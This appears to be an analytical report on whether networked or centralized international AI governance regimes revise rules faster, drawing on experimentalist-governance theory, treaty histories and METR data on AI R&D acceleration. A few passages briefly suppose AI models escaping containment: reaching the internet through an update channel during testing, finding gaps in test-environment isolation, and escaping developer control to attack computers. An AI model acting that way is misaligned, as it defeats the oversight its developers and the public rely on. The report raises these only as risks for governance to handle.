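# Do Networked or Centralized AI Regimes Learn Faster? Experimentalist Governance and the Speed of Rule Revision

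## What it means for an AI regime to adapt

International AI governance consists of the rules, standards and institutions through which governments, companies and international organizations try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Because the technology changes quickly, a rule that fits this year's systems may not fit next year's, and the people who wrote it then have to notice the problem and improve the rule. Scholars disagree about whether this happens faster and better with many linked bodies that try different rules and review each other's results, or with one central body that can turn a lesson into a rule binding on everyone. The disagreement is older than AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from the study of trade and environmental treaties.

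### Central and networked regimes

A regime is the set of rules, norms and decision procedures that govern one international issue. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the political scientist Stephen Krasner's 1982 definition, which includes implicit norms as long as the actors' expectations converge on them. For example, a developer follows part of a regime when it tests its models before release because regulators and competitors all expect it to, even if no statute requires the test.

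In a centralized regime, one body holds authority over the rules for an issue. A networked regime, also called "polycentric" in the literature, consists of several linked bodies, none of which commands the others. A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue without a hierarchy among them. Cihon and colleagues reserve the term for three or more regimes with overlapping membership and potentially troublesome interactions. Overlapping institutions do not necessarily form a network. Two standards bodies can cover the same AI systems for years without reading each other's findings, in which case neither learns much from the other.

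Centralization is a matter of degree. Trade governance is highly centralized because most trade falls under the World Trade Organization (WTO). Environmental governance is much less centralized. It runs through hundreds of agreements, none of which has to give way to the UN Environment Programme where they overlap. AI governance is also decentralized, and Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes it as increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding. The degree of centralization also depends on the level of analysis, since the European Union is a central rule-maker for its member states but one body among many globally.

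Two equally centralized bodies can also differ greatly in how fast they revise their rules. A treaty with a sunset clause, for example, has an expiry date that forces a new decision even if nobody pushes for one. Cihon and colleagues conclude that brittleness, their word for an institution's failure to react when the problem changes, depends far more on such design details than on centralization itself. Any comparison of regimes therefore risks attributing differences in speed to structure when these details caused them.

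### Five stages of adaptation

Adaptation runs from the first sign of trouble to changed behavior and can be divided into five stages. First, someone has to detect a problem, perhaps through an incident or a failed test. Second, someone has to diagnose why the existing rule let the problem through. Third, rule-makers decide on a new rule. Fourth, they bring it into force, which may require ratification, national legislation or a waiting period. Finally, they secure compliance, so that companies or governments change their behavior.

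A regime can lose time at any of these points. Detection can take months even inside a single company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, called it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed that threshold. They published this on November 5, sixteen weeks later. (They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so the delay probably cost little.)

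Treaties tend to be delayed at later stages. According to Cihon and colleagues, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Decisions take longer as membership grows. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut, while the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38 percent cut among 125 parties.

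Adaptation time is the time from the first sign of a problem to compliance with a revised rule. If the stages follow one another, it is simply their sum:

T = t(detect) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(bring into force) + t(comply)

Stages sometimes overlap, as when a company changes its practice before the law takes effect, and the total time is then shorter than the sum of the stages. Coverage is the share of relevant actors that a revised rule governs. The crudest measure counts every actor equally. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, it would often be better to weight developers by their models' capabilities, because a rule could govern twenty small companies and still miss the one with the strongest model.

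A hypothetical case shows why both measures are needed. Ten countries each host one frontier developer and one testing institute, and the institutes share their findings. One institute notices that models under test can reach the internet through a software-update channel. The institutes confirm the leak within two weeks, trace its cause in three more, and agree on a stricter test protocol four weeks after that. Nine weeks is very quick, but the protocol binds each country only once that country adopts it. Four countries adopt it and get their developers to comply by month 8, three more do so by month 26, and the last three never do.

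If the same ten countries had a single authority, it would need 21 months to detect, diagnose and decide, because reports would reach it slowly and its members would haggle. Its rule would then bind all ten developers at once, and they would comply by month 27.

At month 12, the network governs 40 percent of developers and the central authority governs none. At month 30, the network governs 70 percent and the central authority governs all of them. The network has no single adaptation time, because four developers adapt after 8 months, three adapt after 26, and the rest never do. The network is faster if speed is judged by when the first developers change, but the central authority is faster if it is judged by when the last one does.

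### Why fast revision is not the same as learning

In this report, a regime learns when it revises a rule in response to evidence about how the old rule worked, and the new rule serves the regime's goal better. A regime can revise its rules quickly without meeting either condition.

Rule-makers can move quickly in the wrong direction. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to substitutes called hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. According to Cihon and colleagues, the resulting conflict with climate policy lasted until governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment almost three decades later. The switch helped protect the ozone layer but added to global warming, so whether a revision counts as learning depends partly on how broadly the goal is defined.

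Pressure can also change rules when nobody has learned anything new. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement expected trouble in the US Senate, so they settled on pledges and reviews with few legal obligations, which let the United States join by executive approval. That may have been sensible politics, but it was not based on evidence that weaker obligations cut emissions better. If legislators softened an AI rule after lobbying, counting how often the regime updates its rules would overstate how much it had learned. The count would also miss what a regulator learns when it tests a rule, finds that it works and keeps it.

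Networked and centralized regimes are hard to compare because researchers can date and count rule revisions, but it is much harder to establish whether a revision improved matters. This is especially true for AI, where the worst harms are rare or have not happened. Studies that report the speed of revision are therefore easier to find than studies that report its quality, but they do not show whether the revisions were improvements.

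### How fast AI itself moves

Whether a given adaptation time is short or long depends on how much the technology changes in the meantime. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate was 6 points a year for models without that ability. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful, according to Globaia, which charts the index.

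Suppose a regime needs 18 months to get from the first sign of a problem to compliance, which would be quick by the standards of the treaties above. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves 21 points in that time, slightly more than the distance between those two anchor models. The gap between actual releases is nearly the same. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. A regime that spotted a problem in o1 and secured compliance 18 months later would have corrected its rule for a model some 20 points behind the best one on the market. The Uruguay Round took 91 months, about twice the time since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

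Progress does not follow the trend line exactly. In mid-August 2026, Claude Fable 5 still held the top score in Epoch AI's data, about two points below the trend line, which had reached about 164. At the trend rate, that gap equals a little under two months of progress. It is not evidence of a slowdown, because the top score rises in steps.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The evaluators spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval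 of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

At 1.9 times the old rate, an 18-month rule cycle spans nearly three years of progress at the old pace. At 1.4 times it spans a little over two. To face no more change per cycle than before, a regime would have to finish in nine and a half months under the higher figure and in about thirteen under the lower. (Multiplying Epoch's 14 points by 1.9 would be a mistake, because METR's baseline is Anthropic's own earlier progress on the company's own version of the index.)

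These numbers deserve some caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate. Benchmarks also favor tasks with clear answers. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found clear acceleration on several measures, but perhaps less where correctness is hard to verify. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. That difficulty also affects rule-makers, whose detection stage relies on the same kinds of test.

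Not every rule becomes outdated as quickly as the index changes. A duty to report serious incidents may remain useful through many generations of models, while a rule that names a particular test or sets a numerical threshold for what counts as a dangerous model can become outdated within one cycle.

### The dispute and the evidence

Supporters of networks argue that nobody knows in advance which AI rule will work, so the quickest way to find out is to let many bodies try different rules at once and make them explain their results to each other. In their view, mistakes stay local, and a good rule can spread without waiting for the most reluctant government. The process is described by experimentalist governance, the theory that members should set broad goals together, apply them differently, review one another and then revise their rules.

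Supporters of a central body reply that a lesson protects nobody until the developers who could cause harm are required to act on it. A single authority can gather reports from everywhere, hire scarce experts once, and bind every developer on the same day. In a network, the least willing developers can move to a forum with weaker rules. If AI starts advancing twice as fast, letting lessons spread voluntarily over years may be the slower route.

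Cihon and colleagues identify sources of delay in both centralized and networked regimes. Negotiations over a central regime tend to be slow when a few states have clearly unequal stakes in a technology or know far more about it than the rest, and both conditions closely fit AI. But the scattered trade agreements that eventually became the WTO took decades to coalesce, with long periods of inaction. Which kind of regime learns faster therefore depends largely on two questions that theory cannot settle: how far good rules spread through a network when nobody has to adopt them, and how soon a central body hears of a problem and agrees on a response.

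Mathematical models and laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of structure, because the researcher knows the best answer and can change how the members of the group searching for it are connected. We can learn little from them about the last two stages, since no participant has to ratify or obey a rule. Histories of international regimes cover all five stages, with dates, but the cases are few and differ in many ways besides structure. Governments may also have centralized the issues on which they already agreed, which would make central bodies look faster than they are.

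Field studies of peer review and policy trials come closest to observing learning directly, since they can trace whether officials changed a rule after seeing someone else's results. But most cover a single policy area, and a rule can change on paper without changing what anyone does. The record of AI governance, from government testing institutes to binding laws, is the only evidence about AI regimes themselves, and it covers just a few years. Many rules are still in their first version, and companies hold much of the information that would show whether a revision worked.

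## The theory that networks learn faster

Much of the theoretical case for networks comes from the legal scholar Charles Sabel and his co-authors. They start from the view, held by John Dewey and other American pragmatist philosophers, that people find out what they want partly by trying to get it, so their goals and methods change together. If so, a legislature that fixes a goal and a method in the same statute does so before it knows enough about either.

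Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, applied the idea to American government. They proposed that Congress pay states and cities to try their own solutions in fields such as welfare and environmental protection, on condition that each declares its goals, proposes measures of progress and compares its results with the others'. They took the model from manufacturers in fast-changing markets, who had learned to survey the best products and processes in their industry before designing their own. Partners who exchange that much information also discover early when one of them is failing or cheating.

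Their proposal that bears most directly on speed is the rolling best-practice rule. They argue that an ordinary safety standard is a compromise that takes regulators and industry so much effort to reach that they seldom reopen it, even after conditions change. A rolling rule requires every company to do at least as well as the best practice the regulator has identified so far. Companies get a grace period to copy the practice or devise an equivalent. (In another version, the worst performers define the minimum, which rises as they improve.) The standard then changes whenever practice does. This mainly shortens the decision stage of adaptation, because the regulator only has to find that somebody has done better, not negotiate a new rule.

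### The five steps

*Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2007) found a similar pattern in more than a dozen fields of European Union policy, from telecommunications to food safety. *Global Experimentalist Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2014) extended it to global problems and divided it into five steps. The steps describe an ideal type, a pure form that scholars can compare with real institutions. A rule requiring developers to test AI models before release can show how the steps would work.

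Suppose eight governments worry about AI models that help attackers break into computer networks. In the first step, regulators, developers, security researchers and other affected groups discuss the matter until they broadly agree that they share a problem, even if they disagree about its size. For example, governments still disagreed about the size of the risk and the feasibility of substitutes when they began to regulate the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

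Next, they write a framework with open-ended goals. It might state that no developer should release a model until competent testers have checked whether it gives attackers serious help. The framework leaves open who counts as competent, what counts as serious and how long the check should take.

Each government then carries out the framework in its own way. One has a public institute run the tests, another lets developers test their own models and publish the results, and a third licenses private auditors and guarantees them four weeks with each model. De Búrca and colleagues leave this work to "lower-level" actors because those actors know local conditions, such as whether a country has enough skilled testers to staff an institute.

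The fourth step is continuous reporting and peer review, in which members examine one another's rules and results. Governments report which models they tested, what they found and what happened after release. Suppose one government relies on a developer's own testers, who pass a model that turns out to be useful to attackers. A public institute in another country caught the weakness because it insisted on testing a version with the safeguards switched off. The other members then ask the first government why the developer's testers missed it.

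Finally, the members revise their practices and, if necessary, their goals. They might amend the framework to say that testers need a version of the model without safeguards. They might also discover that the worst damage came from models that companies were using internally but had not yet released. "Before release" would then be the wrong moment to test, and the members would have to rewrite the goal itself.

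De Búrca and colleagues count a regime as experimentalist only if it has all five elements. A group of institutes that exchanged test results every month but never had to reconsider its rules would not qualify.

The main argument that networks learn faster is that their members can try different rules at the same time and compare the results. If each testing arrangement needs a year's trial, eight governments can compare eight arrangements after one year, while a central authority that tried them one at a time would need eight years. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because a central authority could also try different arrangements in different regions. The five steps also set no limit on how long a member may take to adopt what its peers have learned. De Búrca and colleagues write about learning under uncertainty and make no claim about how long it takes.

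### What peer review and the penalty default do

Members learn from peer review because they see methods they had not considered being tried on problems like their own. Peer review also changes what accountability means. Ordinarily, a superior gives an instruction and checks whether the subordinate followed it. Sabel and Zeitlin point out that this breaks down when the superior has only a vague idea of its own goals, since a subordinate who departs from the instruction may have found something better. Drawing on a 2003 study of EU policy by Nicolaides and colleagues, they base accountability on explanation instead of obedience. A member has to show how it considered the effects on others and justify its decisions to people who know enough to judge them, usually its peers.

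In the testing example, the government that relied on the developer's tests has broken no rule, but it has to explain why they missed a weakness that another country's institute found. If it has no good answer, the other members have learned something about in-house testing, and the government has a reason to change its system.

American nuclear power provides a real case. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Dorf and Sabel describe an inspection team, including experts on loan from other utilities, that prepares for a week and then observes the plant for two weeks, twelve hours a day. Its report goes to the utility's chief executive and board, and once a year the institute presents a ranking of all plants to the assembled chief executives. Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell by 80 percent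 between 1980 and 1990, and Dorf and Sabel call the institute an unqualified success on such measures. But there was no comparison group, and after Three Mile Island every operator had reason to be careful even without the institute.

Members with something to hide can still send empty reports, or none. Many experimentalist regimes therefore rely on a penalty default, an outcome nobody wants that takes effect if the parties fail to cooperate. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea in 1989 for contract law. Suppose courts hold sellers liable only for losses they could foresee. A buyer who would lose an unusual amount from a late delivery then has a reason to tell the seller in advance, because otherwise the buyer bears the loss. Most parties might have preferred a different rule, but this one leads buyers to share information they would otherwise have withheld.

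Sabel and Zeitlin extend the idea from single contracts to ongoing regimes. From 1998, European electricity regulators, ministries, companies and consumer groups met twice a year in the Florence Forum to work out how to connect national markets. When talks stalled, the European Commission periodically threatened to use its competition-law powers, which could leave the obstructive parties worse off than a compromise. An AI equivalent might be a law that bans the sale of new models in all eight countries if the governments don't agree on a testing protocol by a deadline. Developers would lose sales and governments would lose access to the models, so both would have reason to contribute what they know.

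The threat need not come from a formal superior. For example, the United States can block imports of tuna from fleets that ignore its fishing standards. De Búrca and colleagues think a consumer boycott can work similarly.

### Why the theory keeps a center

The word "polycentric" belongs to a neighboring tradition, the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. De Búrca and colleagues agree with Ostrom that local knowledge is indispensable and that solutions from the center are often unworkable. But in their reading of Ostrom's cases, this knowledge often stays tacit, people keep order by responding to each other in kind, and the center virtually disappears. Experimentalism requires members to explain their choices and, as a rule, to justify their results by measures they have all agreed on. It also keeps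 a center that pools information, organizes the review and occasionally invokes the penalty default.

Two AI testing institutes could cooperate in Ostrom's way for years, each tightening its tests whenever the other did, without either writing down why. Standards might stay high, but a third institute could learn little from the arrangement. Under experimentalist governance, the two would have to record what they tested and why, and send the results to an office that compared them.

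The theory therefore does not oppose networks to a center. Dorf and Sabel's rolling rule needs a regulator that can bind every company. Sabel and Zeitlin have the EU level issue authoritative frameworks and oversee their enforcement, and they write that the most successful arrangements combine local experiments with central coordination. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum 2025) applies the theory to AI but describes it as presuming that there is no central rule-setter. The two descriptions are compatible if the center gathers and compares results but has no authority over the members' rules. The secretariat of the ozone treaty, with six to eight program officers, comes close to this kind of center, while the European Commission has much more power.

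It is more useful to ask which powers a center has. A regime is still networked if its central office only collects reports, but it is largely centralized if that office can compel members to act on them. The distinction also affects how to read the evidence. If AI institutes in several countries learn nothing from each other because nobody compiles their results, that failure is evidence against loose networks but not against experimentalism. Good results in the EU would not show that governments can learn as well without a central body like the Commission.

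### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Sabel and Zeitlin set only two conditions for experimentalist governance. Policymakers must recognize that they do not know how to reach their goals, and no single actor can have the power to impose a solution alone. International AI policy meets both. De Búrca and colleagues propose a more demanding set of four conditions, which they present as hypotheses rather than a finished theory.

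The first is limited foresight at the center, meaning that governments cannot write a comprehensive set of rules and monitor compliance with it. AI fits this well. Crum argues that earlier digital regulation dealt with fairly well-specified risks, such as threats to privacy, whereas AI brings fundamental uncertainty about matters ranging from autonomous weapons to jobs. In *Experimentalist governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2012) write that regulators in this kind of setting must discover precise goals and methods while solving the problem. Monitoring is a partial exception because few companies train the most capable models. A central inspectorate could watch them more easily than it could watch thousands of farms or factories, even if it did not yet know what to look for.

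Governments must also agree on basic principles, though they need not agree on much else. Most endorse both safety and innovation, but even general statements can divide them. Crum notes that China and all EU member states supported the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. In *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2013) associated the method with issues that do not involve "fundamental disagreements or high politics". Competition over frontier AI is surely high politics, but the method may still suit some narrower problems. No government wants criminals to use AI to attack its hospitals, so agreement on testing AI for that ability seems possible, but agreement on military uses does not.

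De Búrca and colleagues' most important warning for AI is that experimentalist governance is "unlikely to thrive" when three circumstances coincide: substantial conflict over who gains and who loses, no effective penalty default, and potential harm from a poor response that is "high and irreversible". High stakes alone do not rule the method out, but frontier AI may well combine all three. Countries compete for its economic and military benefits, and no one has an obvious penalty to impose on those who refuse to cooperate. Some mistakes are also permanent. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), nobody can recall the copies.

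The authors do not explain why irreversibility matters, but a regime can learn from its members' failures only if it survives them. Dorf and Sabel wanted to make it hard to stop an experiment "simply by imagining possible harms" and easy to demand improvements once someone else had done better. That bias is sensible when a city tries a new job-training program. But if the experiment is a lax testing rule for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, it may be safe to learn only from imagined harms.

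Even so, Dorf and Sabel thought that rolling rules could be useful for products whose first real-world failure would be catastrophic, including medicines, food and equipment bound for space. Regulators and producers would identify the points in the process where a hazard can arise. Food producers do this when they list where contamination might enter during harvest, transport or fermentation. They then improve the controls at each point and learn from small deviations before a disaster happens. AI testers could learn in the same way from near misses, such as a model finding a gap in the isolation of its test environment. This works only if disasters have smaller precursors that testers can recognize. Food producers know most of the contaminants to look for, but nobody can yet write a comparable list for frontier AI with much confidence.

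The third condition is an active civil society. Where governments know little and agree on little, outside groups have to help set the agenda and solve problems. Many such groups work on AI, including European Digital Rights, Access Now and Witness, which worked hard to get the EU's AI Act passed, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026). Evaluators such as METR help with the technical work, but companies decide how much of the evidence the evaluators may publish, as Anthropic's redactions showed. Civil society is also much stronger in some countries than in others. De Búrca's *Global Experimentalist Governance and Human Rights* (2017) cites research linking human-rights treaties to better conditions in states with some political liberalization and active domestic groups. China, which has leading AI developers, gives such groups much less room to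 operate.

Frontier AI does worst on the last condition, that reluctant actors cannot block the process without facing a penalty. Without a penalty default, de Búrca and colleagues warn, reluctance "easily drifts into obstructionism". The countries that host the leading developers can in effect veto a global rule by staying out of it. Their developers then carry on as before, and few of them would consider that a penalty. The EU could threaten to close its large market, but it also faces pressure from the United States. According to The Regulatory Review, the Trump administration apparently pressed the EU to loosen its rules for large American AI companies before the European Commission announced in the fall of 2025 that it intended to revise the AI Act.

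Crum identifies a milder incentive. AI companies cannot create enough trust in their products by themselves, so they benefit when a regulator vouches for them. This incentive may persuade firms that sell to cautious customers, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that sees AI mainly as a source of national power.

Meeting all four conditions indicates only that experimentalist governance can take root, not that it outperforms the alternatives. De Búrca and colleagues write that their article "does not seek to evaluate the successes or failures" of the method. They favor it because it is participatory, locally informed and adaptive. Sabel and Zeitlin likewise found that the available evidence did not allow a comprehensive assessment of the EU's new institutions. The founding texts therefore explain how a network could learn faster than a central body without establishing that any network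 has done so.

### The case against early uniformity

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger, in *On the Shoulders of Others*, reach a similar position with a shorter argument. They accept that international harmonization is right once regulators know which goals and means are appropriate, because uniform rules then bring economies of scale. Before then, they consider it premature because it could lock countries into rules that use poor means, pursue the wrong goal, or both. They draw on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who distinguished companies that succeed by producing cheaply at scale from those that succeed by inventing something new. Nobody can plan invention, so the best way to encourage it is to let many people try different things.

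In The Regulatory Review, the same two scholars give the example of early railways. Authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. A uniform international rule from those years might have capped the speed of every train and left boilers unregulated. The scholars still want governments to legislate rather than wait, because doing nothing also shapes how people use the technology. They want governments to collect evidence throughout the life of the rule and treat later changes as normal. They admit that this is difficult, since consensus is hard to win and institutions tend to prefer stability.

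*When AI Rules Diverge* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) argues for harmonization because different rules in the EU, the United States and China raise compliance costs, leave companies unsure of their liability and push them to store data locally. *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation* (Gasser, 2024) concedes that regulatory diversity raises transaction costs, and it supports experimentation only as long as regulators can learn from one another. Without that exchange, companies bear the extra costs while regulators learn almost nothing from the differences between their rules.

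The argument is stronger against uniform rules than against central authority. A central body could let its members try different testing rules for two years and then compare the results, while a network can get stuck with one set of rules if everyone copies the first country to legislate. Some uniformity also helps experiments. If one country counts every successful attack on a model and another counts only those that caused damage, nobody can tell from their figures whose testing rule works better. Harmonizing measurements early and rules later would therefore make sense.

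How much later is hard to determine. Regulators may know enough about the goals and means of boiler safety after a few decades of accidents, because boilers change slowly. But AI may change so fast that the goals and means of AI safety never settle. The argument would then rule out uniform rules indefinitely, however dangerous the gaps between national rules became.

### Objections and replies

Some political scientists think that EU networks cooperate only because a hierarchy stands behind them. Adrienne Héritier, a leading proponent of this view, argues that public authorities can take over regulation if the parties fail. The parties can work out what they would lose, so they bargain. Sabel and Zeitlin reply that in electricity the authorities could not have taken over. Competition law works case by case and after the fact, so it cannot produce the detailed rules that the Florence Forum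 developed, and further legislation would have left gaps. In their view, the threat was effective because the official solution would have been so bad for everyone.

The reply may be right about why the parties cooperated, but somebody still needs the legal power to impose the bad outcome. The European cases relied on the Commission having that power within the EU, but no one has it over AI developers worldwide. Even an authority with that power may not dare to carry out a threat that would hurt everyone, so the threat is not always credible.

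Another complaint is that few real regimes show all five steps. De Búrca and colleagues require all five but allow that actual regimes may only approximate the ideal type. Sabel and Zeitlin define the elements by their function, so a committee in one field and an agency in another can both supply peer review. De Búrca later found all five features in three UN human-rights treaties. Defenders can fairly reply that real cases only approximate any ideal type, and that it is still useful to ask how close a regime comes. The danger is that researchers will apply the label to near misses only when they succeed, in which case no evidence could count against the theory. The 2013 article does discuss failures, but in a section on "unsuccessful or pseudo-experimentalist" governance, and calling a failed regime "pseudo-experimentalist" makes it easy to exclude from the theory's failures.

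Dorf and Sabel also anticipate the worry that a regime that improves its rules in small steps may settle on one that beats similar rules but is worse than a very different one. They answer that local governments are free to choose radically different solutions, so some of them may start closer to the better rule. This holds only while the members differ. Once they have all copied the best rule found so far, the search narrows. Researchers can study this trade-off between spreading good rules and preserving variety directly with models of parallel search.

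For AI, secrecy and rivalry are probably the greatest obstacles. Anyone who expects to do badly has a motive to obstruct comparison. Dorf and Sabel describe laggards who group themselves with other laggards and claim that their modest results are the best that circumstances allow. Dorf and Sabel reply that a few members who want to learn are enough. Those members compare their results, the central agency publishes them, and citizens elsewhere ask why their own government does worse. Publicity can also put strong pressure on companies. After a 1986 US law made facilities report their releases of some 650 chemicals, listed companies that compared badly lost significant share value.

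The design of a rule can also weaken the motive for secrecy. Under tradable pollution permits, a company with a cleaner method profits from hiding it, because its rivals then have to buy its spare permits. Under a rolling best-practice rule, the company gains if its method becomes the standard and its rivals have to catch up. A developer with a better test for dangerous abilities would have the same reason to disclose it, provided a regulator could require competitors to use it.

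Governments' incentives are harder to change. A law article, *AI regulation*, describes states that use their AI, privacy and intellectual-property rules to promote national interests against other states, and companies that try to capture those rules. A report on how a model got around its safeguards can contain trade secrets, help attackers and touch on national security. The nuclear institute shared sensitive reports with operators and the federal regulator but not with the public. Although Dorf and Sabel thought this was too secretive, the institute's example suggests that a closed group can learn. But American utilities then mostly held regional monopolies, and an accident at any plant threatened all of them. AI developers compete for the same customers, and their group would have to include governments that may fear another country's progress in AI more than its accidents.

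## The case for one central rule-maker

The argument for a central body also starts from this kind of rivalry. If members of a network are free to ignore what the others have found, those with the strongest reasons to ignore it probably will. The argument has five steps, and four of them are empirical claims that could be false.

### The binding argument

The first step, that a lesson protects nobody until the developers who could cause harm act on it, is true almost by definition. Supporters of a central body add that many developers will not act until a legally binding rule requires it. This claim is empirical and has exceptions. For example, a company may repair a dangerous flaw within days because its customers or engineers insist.

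The third step is that those with the most to lose are the slowest to adopt rules voluntarily. A rule that delays each release by two months does little harm to a company with no close competitors but a lot to one defending a narrow lead. The early adopters are then mostly those who needed to change least. This is plausible, but a market leader may also welcome an expensive rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford. The behavior of states offers some support for the claim. Cihon and colleagues observe that the powerful states leading in AI had so far resisted global rules on security matters such as landmines and cyberwarfare.

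Late adopters do the most damage in a weakest-link problem, in which one non-complying actor can cause the harm that the rule should prevent. A sea wall, for example, protects an island only as well as its lowest stretch does. The fourth step in the argument is that frontier AI is partly a problem of this kind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a halt to dangerous AI development must cover all countries. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates don't cover how likely any of these developers would be to cause a disaster.

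Many AI harms do not fit this description. A hiring program that discriminates does most of its damage where employers use it, so a country with a good rule benefits even if its neighbors have none. A model that escapes its developer's control and attacks computers abroad fits the description much better.

The steps so far can be written in terms of adaptation time. Let N be the time a network needs to get from the first sign of a problem to a better rule, and let aᵢ be the further delay before developer i complies. Let C be the time a central authority needs to get from the first sign to compliance by everyone. In a pure weakest-link problem, protection arrives only with the last developer, so the central authority is faster if

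C < N + max(aᵢ)

Under the inequality, the network can find rules much faster than the central authority and still take longer to reach full compliance. If one developer never complies, the right-hand side has no limit, and any authority that eventually secures full compliance is faster. For a harm that each country can prevent at home, the better comparison is between C and N plus the average delay, which can be far shorter than the longest delay.

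The final step, that only a common authority can shorten the longest delay, is the weakest. Governments can close their markets to a developer, and chip makers can refuse to supply it. Few countries host frontier developers, so two or three national laws with the same content might cover nearly all of them. Supporters of a central body can reply that governments would have to bargain again at every revision to keep those laws the same. That is a good reply if the rules need frequent revision, as they probably do in AI, but a weak one for a rule that governments could agree on once and leave alone.

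### Slow to found, brittle afterwards

When Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2020, the debate was mostly about whether AI needed a central institution at all, and they saw slowness as a disadvantage of having one. They pointed partly to how long earlier regimes took to set up. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, took eleven years from the start of negotiations to entry into force. But these delays arose in creating or renegotiating a regime, not in changing a rule within one. A central AI body would therefore face them mainly at the start, although the technology would be changing quickly during that time.

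The other part was brittleness, because the features that make an institution stable can also keep it from changing. Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization's difficulty in reforming its own rule-making in the 1990s. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target. Their example is undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic, though they note that powerful actors can dominate a network too, because they can afford to send representatives to every forum. A network fails completely only if all its parts fail at once, while an ineffective central body may survive for decades and block better ones.

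The WTO's rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Few networks could influence behavior so far outside their own field. But this fear also discouraged negotiators from trying measures that might have worked, so a central body's binding power can reduce the number of experiments to learn from.

Cihon and colleagues thought that design mattered more than whether governance was centralized. They therefore considered that a modular central organization might be desirable, but warned that locking in a poor one could be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they wanted somebody to monitor whether the existing bodies contradicted one another, coordinated their work and filled gaps. The journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, keeps both recommendations and applies the same trade-offs to high-level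 machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Later proposals focus less on whether to centralize and more on how. Because founding an international agency is slow, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes growing one out of a network in five phases. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would begin by evaluating frontier models and then set up ways to share data and test together. Governments would use the AI summits to develop common safeguards. Monitoring of companies' compliance would start only after that, and inspections of data centers would be tried in the last phase. The early learning would therefore happen in the network, before the agency had the authority to act on it.

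Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a single international project with a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence, modeled on Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Its rules would bind only one developer, so the compliance stage would be very short. But there would be no second developer whose different methods could reveal a mistake. To limit that danger, the project would avoid irreversible decisions where possible.

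### How a central body can revise its rules quickly

Treaty-makers have developed several devices to keep central regimes from becoming brittle. Many of them change what happens when members do nothing.

Under the usual procedure, a treaty amendment binds only states that ratify it, and it often takes effect only after a set number have done so. A busy or indifferent government therefore helps preserve the old rule. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment binds every member that does not object by a deadline, so indifferent governments no longer delay it and opponents have to state their objections.

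Majority voting shortens the decision stage. When members decide by consensus, the most reluctant one sets the pace. Under a two-thirds rule, negotiators can stop once they have persuaded two-thirds of the members. However, an outvoted member may comply slowly or leave, in which case the regime loses the time it saved on the decision.

A treaty can keep the provisions that should last in its main text and put those that will change in technical annexes. The main text might require developers to test their models, while an annex lists the tests and a committee of experts updates it. This works well if the details are technical. But in AI, a single number can determine whose models are legal, so governments are unlikely to leave it to a committee without keeping some control.

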